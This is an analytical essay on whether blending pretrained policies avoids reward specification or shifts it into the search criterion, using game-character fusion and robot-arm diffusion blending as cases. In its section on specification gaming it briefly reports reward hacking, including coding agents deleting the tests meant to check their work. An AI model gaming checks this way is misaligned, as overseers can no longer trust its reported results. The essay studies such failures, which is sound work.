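# Does composing pretrained policies remove reward specification or move it to the search criterion?

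## What is claimed, and what a search over policies needs

Policy composition is a group of machine-learning techniques for combining existing behaviours into new ones. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. To produce one by reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a formula or learned model that scores the agent's states, actions or outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize its score. Composition skips this step for the new behaviour. Instead, the engineer combines policies from a policy library, a fixed set of pretrained policies, into a blend that is not trained on the new task.

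Some researchers present composing pretrained policies as a way to avoid writing rewards. *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2021) offers game designers the styles they want "without having to define many and possibly poorly-designed reward functions". It is less clear whether composition removes the difficulty of specifying what an agent should do or moves it to the criterion for choosing the blend.

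A household robot that clears the dinner table will serve as an example. Suppose its maker has trained three policies, with these (invented) results:

| Policy | Minutes per run | Breakages per 100 runs | Loudness (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 4 | 70 |
| Careful | 14 | 1 | 65 |
| Quiet | 12 | 2 | 45 |

The owner wants something in between, and would rather not train a fourth policy to get it.

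### Why people want to avoid writing rewards

A reward function for this robot would have to weigh minutes, plates and noise against one another, and people are bad at making such trade-offs. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) repeat an older complaint that it is hard to put a dollar cost on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork.

Training also tends to find whatever the formula leaves out. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a measure but defeats its purpose. Newer models still do this. *Coding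 or Cheating?* (2026) reports that coding agents are known to delete the tests meant to check their work.

Intent is what the user wants, including what they would object to if they saw it. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for intent. The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the loss of agreement between the two when somebody optimises the proxy. Specification gaming is one form of it, but the loss can be much less striking than in the flipped-block example. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but harmless, since it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms strictly above a better one. But a proxy that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic (one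 point to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (two points).

In this example, the damage comes from ranking policies in the wrong order. A score used only to choose among finished policies can do the same damage as a reward used in training, because it can also rank them wrongly.

### Three ways of combining policies

The library contains policies π₁, …, πₙ, and the blend weights w₁, …, wₙ set how much each policy contributes. In the simplest schemes, the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

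In the crudest method, the robot draws policy i with probability wᵢ before each run and follows it to the end. The average of any quantity over many runs is then the weighted average of the individual policies' averages. For example, choosing the fast and careful policies with equal probability gives an average of 10 minutes per run and 2.5 breakages per 100 runs, although each run follows only one of them. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses this averaging property for agents that observe only part of their situation.

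Another method mixes at every step. In state s the blend takes action a with probability

π_w(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a | s).

The robot can now use the fast policy to cross the room and the careful one to pick up a glass. Its results are no longer a simple average of the table's rows, because each policy acts in situations created by another. Where actions are continuous, as with motor commands, an engineer can also average the commands themselves. This works for speeds but works badly when one policy steers left of a chair and another steers right.

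The remaining method multiplies probabilities:

π_w(a | s) = (1/Z(s)) Πᵢ πᵢ(a | s)^wᵢ,

where Z(s) rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, favour this form for simulated bodies because several policies can shape the same action, as when a person walks and carries something. With weighted sums, each action comes from one policy alone. Multiplication also gives a confident policy more pull, and a policy that assigns an action almost no probability comes close to vetoing it. Something similar is possible for diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in many small steps. *CFG-Policy* (2026) adds the weighted refinements of two policies at each step, one of them frozen and the other still being trained, and, under certain conditions, reads the result as a product of this kind.

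The choice between sums and products can change the robot's behavior even when the policies and weights stay the same. Suppose the robot, carrying plates, reaches a narrow gap beside a vase. The fast policy would rush through with probability 0.70, edge through with 0.20 and go around with 0.10. The careful policy's probabilities for the same actions are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. With equal weights, the sum gives 0.375, 0.325 and 0.30, so rushing through is the most likely action. The product gives about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.31, so edging through is the most likely.

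### Choosing the weights

Most systems do not leave the weights to chance. They search for them, and the search has the form

w* = argmax_w S(blend(w)),

which means: of all the weights allowed, take those whose blend has the highest S. The search criterion S is the signal by which one blend is chosen over others. It may be a success rate, a person's verdict or something else again.

In much of the research, S is explicitly a reward. Peng and colleagues freeze their trained policies and use the new task's reward to train a new network that sets the weights. *Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (Mishra, Anand and colleagues, 2023) describes learning the weights from a task reward as the general pattern in the literature on combining skills. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the mixture of its experts with the highest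 expected reward, and lets the weights change from state to state. Such systems may learn faster, but somebody still has to write a reward for each new task.

The claim is more interesting where S is something other than a reward. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot asks for the fewest breakages possible in an average of ten minutes or less, and the robot picks one policy per evening. The blend that best meets this criterion is half fast and half careful, with 2.5 breakages per 100 runs. The second-best is one-third fast and two-thirds quiet, which also averages ten minutes and has about 2.7 breakages per 100 runs. If a child is asleep next door, the owner would surely prefer the second blend, because it is quiet on two evenings out of three and the first is loud every evening. Nobody wrote a reward function and every policy in the library works as intended, but the search still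 returned the wrong blend because the criterion didn't include noise.

### Why selection needs an ordering

It is hard to see how even a cleverer procedure could do without a criterion. Any procedure that picks one of several candidate blends because it suits a purpose has ranked that blend at least as high as the others for that purpose. Picking at random avoids this ranking but does not select for any purpose.

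A person's selections form a single ranking of all blends only if they are consistent with one another. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions. An option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. If two options tie on a small menu, the person must choose both or neither from any larger menu that contains them. Choices that meet both conditions on every menu amount to a complete ranking. If there are finitely many blends, anyone can number them from worst to best and use the numbers as S, so the formula above also covers people who never give a score and only point at the clip they prefer.

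Real people break these conditions. The encyclopedia's example is a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple but would take it if there were also an orange. A robot owner who always picks the middle speed breaks them too. Offered blends that take 6, 10 and 14 minutes, she picks the 10-minute one, but offered 10, 14 and 18, she picks the 14-minute one, so no single ranking of blends fits her choices. Her rule is still a specification, but it refers to the menu as well as the blend, so the outcome depends on who draws up the menu.

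An ordering is weaker than a reward function, so advocates of composition are right that a system can have no reward function for a new behaviour. Abel and colleagues separate what a task is from how to express it to a learning agent. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a ranking of policies or of whole runs, and prove that no reward function of the standard step-by-step kind can express some of these tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple example, "always go in the same direction". A reward that makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal also makes it optimal to switch between them, because it scores each step without regard to earlier ones. A person who compares whole runs can easily tell which ones keep to a single direction. Users of a system without a reward function may therefore even be able to ask for things that such a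 reward could not express, but they have still supplied an ordering.

### Two apparent exceptions

Some systems involve no search. The simplest rule in Sestini and colleagues' work averages the policies with equal weights, so there is no S to maximise. But the designer still decides which policies to include, to weight them equally, and to combine them with a sum. At the narrow gap, the choice of a sum alone changed whether rushing past the vase was the robot's most likely action. If the designer tries several rules and keeps the one with the best results, that is a search over rules instead of weights.

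In other systems the user sets the weights by hand, perhaps with a slider for each policy. The criterion is then the user's judgement of what the robot does, or of what they expect it to do, rather than a formula. This is probably as close to the user's intent as a criterion can get, but it is limited by what the user notices and how many settings they have the patience to try.

Sliders on policies are easy to confuse with sliders on outcomes. DeepMind's *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* imagines a commuter with a "dictionary" of known routes, each with a length and ratings for coffee and food. One route has length 4, coffee 3 and food 5. With weights of −1.5 for distance and 1 for coffee, the route is worth −3. On a hungry day, when food also has a weight of 1, it is worth 2. The agent can re-rank its routes immediately, without new training. A user who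 sets these weights is writing a short reward function. Turning up "quiet" on the robot doesn't specify a reward, and the user has to find out from the result what the setting does.

### What "removed" and "relocated" would mean

Composing pretrained policies would remove specification if a user could get the behaviour they want without anyone having to correctly state or judge what counts as good for the new task. It would relocate specification if someone still had to do this, but somewhere other than in a reward function for that task. Relocation can be well worth having even though the judgement is still necessary. Picking the better of two clips may be much easier than writing a formula, and a blend of three decent policies has less room for strange behaviour than a policy trained from nothing. How far a small set of candidates protects against a bad proxy is partly a mathematical question.

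Specification can enter in three places: the training of the library, the combination rule, and the search criterion. In *Lever* (2026), a system for reusing policies, each library policy was trained on its own reward. *PoEM* (2026) starts from policies trained from the same model on different rewards, with a penalty for straying from that model. Somebody chose those rewards, and the choices affect any blend of the policies. If none of the robot's policies can handle crystal, no setting of the weights is likely to produce that skill. A designer also makes a specification choice in the combination rule, for example by picking a product over a sum. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so counting all three is consistent with their usage.

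### Questions to put to each system

To locate the specification in a given system, it helps to ask what signal selects the blend, who supplies that signal, how hard the search optimises it, what it leaves out, and what work composition saved.

The source of the signal affects how easy it is to produce and how useful it is. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour and groups them by whether the judgement comes from a person, a written rule, a learned model or the robot policy's own internal signals. It finds that high scores are less informative about the task when judgements are easier to produce and more plentiful.

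A flawed score can be good enough for light use, so it matters how strongly the search optimizes it. Wan and colleagues distinguish between ranking candidates produced without access to the score, where errors tend to average out, and searching for candidates that score highly, where one rare flaw can be enough to spoil the result. Choosing among three finished policies is the milder case, while tuning state-dependent weights over thousands of trials is closer to ordinary training.

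The score may not reflect what the signal leaves out. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealised mixture of fixed policies where training adjusts only the weights, the weight of every policy below the top score shrinks to zero. The researchers then built a language model that imitated two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse, although the questions were identical. After training on the A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B. The researchers chose this artificial setup to make the effect visible, but a library policy that does best on the measured tasks could behave badly on the rest in the same way.

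Saving computing time is separate from saving specification effort. The owner of the table-clearing robot avoids a training run and the reward function it would have needed. But she still has to find out that noise matters, either when she writes the search criterion or after the robot wakes a child.

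## Game characters: fusing policies by a fixed rule

Game designers often want a variation on a character that already works, such as an enemy that fights as well as before but more sneakily, or one that can use a newly added item. Sestini and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper for these designers. Their early system is simple enough that we can see where someone still has to specify the behavior they want.

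The designer keeps the trained character's policy as the main policy π₀ and trains a small sub-policy for each new trait. A fixed formula then merges these policies, a step called policy fusion. Nobody trains the merged policy or searches for its weights.

### Four rules and one decision

Suppose there are K sub-policies, π₁ to π_K, and all the policies choose from the same list of actions. The mixture rule is the sum from the previous section with every policy weighted equally, at 1/(K+1), and the product rule is the product from that section with every exponent set to one.

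The other two rules use entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

Hₖ(s) = −(1/ln|A|) Σₐ πₖ(a | s) ln πₖ(a | s),

where |A| is the number of actions. It is 0 if the policy is certain of one action and 1 if it finds them all equally likely. (The paper's printed formula misplaces the logarithm and gives negative values. The weighted rule below needs the scaled version.) Both rules pick out the sub-policy k* with the lowest entropy in the current state. The entropy-threshold rule follows that sub-policy if H_k* < H₀ + ε, where the designer sets ε, and otherwise follows the main policy. The entropy-weighted rule mixes the two:

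π_f(a | s) = H_k* π₀(a | s) + (1 − H_k*) π_k*(a | s).

Suppose the main policy collects red boxes and the only sub-policy collects green balls. A ball is within reach and a box is further ahead. With three actions and invented probabilities, the rules give:

| | Go forward | Turn | Pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy (entropy 0.36) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Sub-policy (entropy 0.41) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
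| Mixture | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Product | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Entropy threshold, ε = 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Entropy-weighted | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Only the entropy-weighted rule makes picking up the ball the most likely action, which is sensible for an agent that should collect both. The main policy gets 41% of the weight because the sub-policy's entropy is 0.41, and the main policy's own entropy doesn't enter the formula. The threshold rule does compare the two entropies, and with an ε of 0.1 it would use the sub-policy.

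### Boxes and balls

The first experiment uses MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator. The agent sees a small camera image and moves around one large room with up to five objects. The researchers wrote two rewards, +1 for each red box and +1 for each green ball, and trained one policy on each. For comparison, they trained another policy from scratch on the sum of the two rewards and fine-tuned the red-box policy on the same sum. Over 1,000 test episodes (complete runs of the game), every fusion rule earned more combined reward than the main policy. The entropy-weighted rule did best and matched both policies trained on the sum.

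So fusion can work, but the reward it replaced here was very easy to specify. Anyone who can write "+1 for a red box" and "+1 for a green ball" can add them. Fusion saved training episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Design and Validation of Modern Computer Games* (Sestini, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports 1,000 training episodes for each of the two policies and 3,000 for the baseline.

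### Fighters in a dungeon

DeepCrawl, a turn-based dungeon game with randomly generated levels and 19 actions, is a harder test. The main policy's handwritten reward subtracts 0.01 per step and another 0.1 for an impossible move. For a win, it adds ten times the fraction of health the character has left.

Sestini and colleagues first tried to make the character stronger. They trained one sub-policy to fetch and use a particular object, and another to collect items that raise the character's statistics. Fusing either with the main policy raised the win rate against the original character by more than 10%. With both added, the entropy-weighted character won over 70% of its games. The main reward fell in all of these fusions even as the win rate rose, and they infer that this reward was probably not well designed for producing competitive agents. This may be because it rewards remaining health,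 so a narrow win scores low.

With the item-collecting sub-policy, the fused character also beat characters that were retrained or fine-tuned on the summed rewards. The researchers suspect the sum was the problem, because a handwritten reward and a learned one have different scales. Fusion does seem to avoid some specification work here, since nobody has to balance the two rewards. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* shows how this balancing can go wrong. A designer wanted an agent to reach a goal without hugging the walls. When the style reward outweighed the task reward, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls instead of to the goal.

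In the style experiments, the researchers trained sub-policies to avoid items, to fight hand to hand like the game's Warrior class, and to shoot like its Archer class. The mixture rule failed completely at avoiding items. The product rule avoided them but strayed far from the main policy. The entropy-weighted rule added the style with the smallest loss of main reward. It reproduced the Warrior's style but only partly reproduced the Archer's.

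Finally, the researchers changed the game. When they added a useful new object, a character retrained from scratch in the new version ignored it, while the fused character used it. After further additions, including a tile that kills instantly, a fusion of four policies again did better than retraining. The first comparison somewhat favors fusion, because the retrained character had only the original reward, while the sub-policy had been trained specifically with the new object. The researchers expect that a well-tuned baseline would probably beat fusion but require a lot of human effort and time.

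Training the main policy took about 66 hours on one graphics card and training a sub-policy took about six, so the researchers call their method about ten times faster. A studio with many characters would save more computing time, since it could fuse the same sub-policy with each of them.

### Where the specification sits

Most of the specification happens when the library's policies are trained. The MiniWorld policies and DeepCrawl's main policy learned from handwritten rewards. The DeepCrawl sub-policies came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. This lets a designer demonstrate a style, such as sneaky play, without having to define it.

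Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, introduced the version used here. It trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy in training. The other is the policy, which earns the reward

r̂(s, a) = ln D(s, a) − ln(1 − D(s, a)).

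This is positive when the discriminator rates the step as more likely to be the demonstrator's than the policy's. As the policy imitates better, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences. The reward learned by the end of training can then be used to train new policies.

The discriminator may also learn to distinguish levels instead of behavior. If the demonstrations cover a few random levels and the policy plays on others, the discriminator can tell demonstrations from the policy's play by the number of objects in each level. Learning the reward only on the levels that the demonstrator played, then using it to train a policy on all levels, avoids this problem. In Sestini's thesis, 20 demonstrations were enough with this method for two DeepCrawl tasks, and ten were enough for a third. Without it, 1,000 demonstrations gave similar results on the first two tasks and still fell short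 on the third.

In those tests the demonstrator was a policy trained on a handwritten reward, so there was a known reward to check the results against. A designer inventing a new style has no such reward. For the fusion experiments, a human expert supplied most of the demonstrations, and existing trained characters supplied those for the Warrior and the Archer. The designer still specifies the behaviour, but by playing it. This may be easier than writing a formula, but when Sestini surveyed 16 game professionals about a different tool that learns by imitation, one objected that "demonstrations take time, which would push busy level designers to not use it".

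The fusion rule is also part of the specification, and the researchers chose it by its results. They compared four rules by total reward in MiniWorld, and by rewards, win rates and statistics of fighting style in DeepCrawl, then recommended the winner. This was a search over four candidates, and its criterion included the kind of handwritten reward that designers were supposed to do without. A designer who adopts the winning rule doesn't have to repeat the search, but then no signal from the new task can correct a bad fusion unless the designer notices it while watching the character.

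### When the confident policy is irrelevant

The entropy-weighted rule assumes that a sub-policy is confident when its speciality matters and uncertain otherwise. Suppose a sub-policy has learned to fetch a potion, but the character has already drunk the only one and is standing next to a weakened enemy. The main policy attacks with probability 0.96, and steps east or retreats with probability 0.02 each. The sub-policy was never trained to be uncertain when there is no potion to fetch, and it steps east with probability 0.98 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.01.

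The sub-policy's entropy is about 0.10, so it gets 90% of the weight. The fused character steps east with probability 0.88 and attacks with probability 0.11. Making the main policy completely certain would hardly help, because its weight would still be 10%. The error comes from the rule, which uses confidence as a measure of relevance. Neither policy is faulty on its own task, and no search has exploited a loophole.

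How often this would happen depends on whether policies become less certain in unfamiliar situations, and the evidence is mixed. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020), Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues used entropy to detect states that an agent had not met in training. Their method was competitive with the best standard detectors in randomly generated environments. But *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) reports that policy entropy hardly responded to novelty in its experiments, and warns that the policy alone may not help detect it.

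A policy's entropy also depends on its training. Many training methods add a bonus for varied actions, and Sestini's thesis sets the bonus coefficient to 0.5 in one environment and 0.1 in another. Two equally good sub-policies could therefore get different weights because of a training setting. *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds a related problem in agents that learn to combine given policies while earning such a bonus. If the policies' entropies differ, the agent keeps choosing one or a few policies with high entropy, whereas the rule for game characters favours low entropy.

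### Later work on styled agents

Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024), in *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, argue that any fixed rule can let one policy dominate. They fuse a task policy with a policy for the user's preference by taking the square root of the product of their probabilities and rescaling. In a small navigation task, the user wanted the agent to visit a certain region on the way to its target. With the fixed rule, the agent spent an average of 3.8 of its 20 steps in the region and scored only 0.60 on the task, where 1.00 is perfect. The researchers then made the preference policy more random whenever the agent had satisfied the preference enough. The average time in the region fell to 1.5 steps, and the task score rose to 1.00.

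The preference policy learned from scores that a simulated human gave to whole runs. Each score was the number of times the run met the preference, so an agent that kept returning to the region earned a higher score, although a user who wants a stop on the way presumably wants one visit. The dynamic rule compensates with a threshold for "enough", which somebody has to set.

Other work has returned to rewards, trying to make them easier to write or adjust. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite, Sestini and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set the weights of a racing reward from a one-sentence goal. After each training run, the model received a summary of the results and revised the weights. The share of successful laps rose from 12% to 74% after one revision and 80% after five. A human expert working from the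 same summaries reached a peak of 94%, but then made a change that cut the share to 26%. People still wrote the reward's components, such as speed and a penalty for leaving the road.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the whole reward for the racing game and a second model choose among the trained drivers. They avoided a numerical success measure because "designing this metric is not necessarily simpler than directly designing the reward function". The same objection applies to a search over policy blends when someone has to invent the score.

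Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, achieve much of the flexibility that fusion was meant to provide, but with handwritten rewards. Their agent for the action game *Horizon Forbidden West* trains on a task reward plus 18 style rewards, and receives the style weights as an input. A player can change the weights during a fight, and the agent switches weapons in under a second on average. In 57,000 test battles, it generally followed the requested style, but this sometimes lowered its win rate. Turning up the preference for hand-to-hand combat can cut the rate from nearly 1.0 to 0.4.

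Three of the styles reward the agent for removing parts from enemy machines. The formula counts a part as removed whether the agent detaches it or destroys it, so the agent learned to fire explosives, which often take off several parts at once. The researchers call this a crude strategy. Demonstrations of careful part removal might have prevented it if the discriminator had learned to recognise the care.

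## Robot arms: choosing the blend by success rate

*Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes General Policy Composition, a method for robot arms that combines two policies trained for the same task. Unlike the fixed fusion rules for game characters, this method tests blends in different proportions and keeps the one that succeeds most often.

They present this as a cheaper way to improve a robot than further training. Fine-tuning on new demonstrations needs expensive data, and reinforcement learning, they write, "introduces the complexity of reward engineering and extensive online interaction". Users of their method don't write a reward function, but the algorithm stores each blend's success rate in what they call "reward pools" and returns the weight with the highest rate. A success rate is the average of a reward that is 1 for a completed run and 0 for a failed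 one, so the search maximises a very simple reward that the designers of the test have already written.

### Blending two policies as they remove noise

A diffusion policy refines random noise step by step into a sequence of movements, much as an image generator turns static into a picture. During training, engineers add noise to recorded demonstrations, and the network learns how to change a noisy sequence to make it more like a demonstrated one. Researchers call this estimated direction of change a "score", but it does not measure how well the robot performs.

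At each step, General Policy Composition computes both policies' directions, s₁ and s₂, for the same noisy sequence and takes a weighted average:

ŝ = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂, with w between 0 and 1.

The program moves the sequence a little in this direction and repeats the calculation until the noise is gone. This is roughly the weighted product described earlier, so it favours movements that are likely under both policies. The policies can differ in design and sensors, as long as they produce the same kind of movement.

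Cao and colleagues support the averaging with a proof. Suppose there is an ideal direction s*, and measure a blend's error by its expected squared distance from it:

Q(w) = E‖w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂ − s*‖².

Plotted against w, this is a parabola that opens upwards, or a flat line if the two policies make identical errors. The best w between 0 and 1 gives an expected squared error no higher than that of either policy alone. If the policies make independent errors of equal average size, with no consistent bias, an even blend halves the expected squared error. If one policy is much worse and errs in the same way as the other, the better policy alone is best. A second result bounds how far the finished movement can drift from the ideal one, and this bound shrinks with the error at each step.

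Both results concern closeness to an ideal movement, not success rates, and a smaller upper bound on drift doesn't guarantee less drift in practice. Because s* is unknown, the researchers can't calculate the best weight, so they try different weights and judge each by whether the robot finishes the task.

### Eleven candidates

The search tries values of w from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. At 0.0 and 1.0 it uses only one policy, so the winning "blend" is sometimes just one of the original policies. The networks stay fixed during the search, which Cao and colleagues say takes about 2.5 hours, compared with days for training.

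The search still requires a setting where the robot can fail repeatedly. Testing 11 weights with 100 rollouts (complete attempts) each takes 1,100 runs per task for each pair of policies. A simulator can handle that many. On their real robot, the researchers tested only six weights with 20 trials each, which still required 120 physical runs per task.

The parent policies had already learned each task by imitation. *RoboTwin* (2025), which introduced one of the simulated benchmarks, supplies scripts that generate expert demonstrations for every task. *Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026) describes the standard protocol for version 2.0, in which researchers train a policy on 50 demonstrations per task. The demonstrations had therefore replaced a reward function before any blending. The search adds reliability at a task that the library already covers.

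Making a diffusion policy do something different requires another kind of signal. In *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025), the user supplies images of outcomes to seek or avoid. A separate model predicts where a movement will lead, and its predictions steer the denoising steps towards the wanted images. In simulated tasks with objects such as drawers and switches, the robot showed the requested behaviour 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as without steering. The images specify the behaviour, and an engineer has to set the steering strength, since steering too strongly can make the movements incoherent.

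### Where blending helped and where it did not

In seven tasks from RoboTwin 1.0, Cao and colleagues blended a policy that uses a colour camera with one that uses a point cloud, a set of 3D positions from a depth sensor. The table gives success rates over 100 rollouts, and its last two columns exclude the two original policies.

| Task | Camera policy | Point-cloud policy | Best mixture | Weight on camera policy |
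|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Cup Place | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.2 or 0.4 |
| Shoe Place | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Dual Bottles Pick (Hard) | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| Dual Bottles Pick (Easy) | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Dual Shoes Place | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.4 or 0.5 |
| Pick Apple Messy | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Block Hammer Beat | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.1 |

Blending helped when both parent policies succeeded more than about 30% of the time, and the best weight usually favoured the better parent. It did not help when one parent was very poor. In Block Hammer Beat, giving a tenth of the weight to a policy that never succeeded cut the success rate from 76% to 61%, and giving it a fifth cut it to 30%.

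On six tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, the researchers added a third policy, RDT, which also takes written instructions. The three pairs had average success rates 0.05 to 0.07 higher than the better policy in each pair. These averages include tasks where blending lowered the success rate. In Turn Switch, every blend that used both RDT and the point-cloud policy scored between 0.42 and 0.59, and the 0.71 reported for the pair is the score of the point-cloud policy alone.

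On Robomimic (three simulated tasks with a robot arm) and PushT (pushing a block across a flat surface), blending pairs of policies raised average success rates by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points. For the pair with the largest gain, choosing the better parent for each task, without blending, would account for about five of the 7.6 points. One parent in that pair averaged 78.8% over the four tasks. The other was better at two of them but succeeded only 13% of the time at lifting a cube. Using the better parent for each task would have averaged 84.1%, and the blends averaged 86.4%.

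The combination rule can matter more than the search. Cao and colleagues also tested a rule called "logical AND", which recalculates the weights at every denoising step so that the sequence's probability changes equally under both policies. For one pair of policies on Robomimic and PushT, its average success rate was 65%, compared with 39% for the better parent and 41% for the search over fixed weights. The rule takes more computation and doesn't directly apply to flow-based policies, a related family that the fixed-weight method can handle.

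### Who decides what counts as success

In simulation, the benchmark's designers decide what counts as success. Each RoboTwin task has a checker, code that reads the simulator's state and reports success or failure. For a hammering task, *RoboTwin* suggests checking that the nail has reached the correct depth. Robomimic has similar rules. For example, lifting a cube counts as a success once the cube is a few centimetres above the table.

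PushT scores usually measure how much of a target outline the block covers. Cao and colleagues call their PushT figures success rates, but the 200 pass-or-fail rollouts they report can't produce a value such as 12.06%. They must have counted partial coverage or run more trials. They give no rule for success on the real robot, so presumably the people running the trials judged it.

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how well a robot succeeds or how narrowly it fails. Setting a cup down gently gets the same result as dropping it onto its coaster, and finishing quickly gets the same result as barely beating the time limit. A cup that lands a millimetre outside the permitted area fails, as does one that lands on the floor. If two blends succeed equally often but one squeezes the cup much harder, the search ranks them equally.

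Designers can add conditions to the success test. In one *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) task, a robot must lift jelly, return it and release it without damaging it at any point. But someone had to think of damage and decide how to detect it, which is much the same work as writing a reward.

Checkers can also be wrong about the things they are supposed to cover. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, had a language model compare the checkers for 142 tasks with the written instructions, then staged the suspicious cases in simulation. They found 31 defects across 25 of the 50 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0. In one task, the robot had to press a bell. The original checker passed 95% of the runs by a policy called X-VLA, but a repaired checker passed only 20%, because the gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. Another policy kept all its successes under the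 repaired checker. A search that relied on the original checker could not have distinguished X-VLA's false successes from real ones.

In ten of the defects, the benchmark counted a run as a success while the object was still in the gripper. It ends each run at the first success, so it doesn't record what happens next. When Song and colleagues let these ten runs continue, every object ended up in the right place, but some dropped a few centimetres to get there, which would matter for a fragile object such as a wine glass.

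The opposite error, failing a run that succeeded, could penalise blends in particular. In RoboTwin 2.0's version of the cup task, the checker requires the last gripper command to be more than 80% open, so a run that ends with a 70% command fails even if the cup is standing on its coaster and the arm has moved away. Averaging two policies that open the gripper by different amounts might produce such a command. Cao and colleagues' cup experiment used version 1.0, which the audit did not cover. Across five policies, repairing the checkers changed the verdict on 3.1% to 5.6% of RoboTwin 2.0 runs but did not change the policies' overall ranking.

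A success rate also depends on the scenes in the test. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) moved the blocks in the CALVIN benchmark to other starting positions from the range used in training. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. A blend chosen by its success rate on one fixed set of positions may likewise do worse on others.

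### Why the best result looks too good

More trials don't correct a faulty checker, which repeats its mistakes in every run, but they do reduce the effect of chance. If a blend truly succeeds 70% of the time, its success rate over 100 independent runs has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046.

Suppose all 11 weights give blends with this same true success rate. The search still picks the blend with the highest of 11 noisy measured rates. On average, the highest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.59 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen blend will seem to succeed about 77% of the time, 7 percentage points more than it really does. This is the winner's curse, the tendency to overrate the best-scoring of many noisily scored candidates.

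The average gains on RoboTwin 2.0 were 0.05 to 0.07, so selection alone could produce gains of about this size. Averaging over six tasks doesn't remove the problem, because the researchers took the maximum separately for each task, and each maximum is likely to be too high.

The true inflation is probably smaller than 0.07, because many of the blends were clearly worse than the rest. With only three serious candidates, it falls to about 0.04. If the blends were tested from the same starting positions, their chance errors would also be correlated, which would reduce the inflation further. Some of the improvements look real. In Place Burger Fries, blends of RDT and the point-cloud policy scored between 0.77 and 0.83 at five neighbouring weights, while the better of the two policies alone scored 0.72. The evidence for the same pair is weaker in Stack Bowls Three, where three neighbouring weights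 scored 0.73, 0.55 and 0.71.

The winner's curse cannot explain the result for Empty Cup Place. The best blend beat the better parent by 0.24, more than three times the inflation in the worked example. Five neighbouring weights also scored between 0.84 and 0.86, so the result does not depend on one lucky set of runs.

The real-robot results are much weaker evidence:

| Task | Camera policy | Point-cloud policy | Best blend |
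|---|---|---|---|
| Place Bottles | 7/20 | 11/20 | 13/20 |
| Hang Mug | 5/20 | 6/20 | 7/20 |
| Clean Table | 12/20 | 7/20 | 14/20 |
| Punch Holes | 7/20 | 6/20 | 9/20 |

The best blend beat the better parent by two successes on each of three tasks and by one on the fourth. If all six weights had a true success rate of one half, the best would still beat the better parent by about 1.6 successes on average. In Clean Table, successes rose from 7 to 14 between neighbouring weights and fell to 10 at the next. The winning weight in that task also favoured the worse parent, contrary to the usual pattern.

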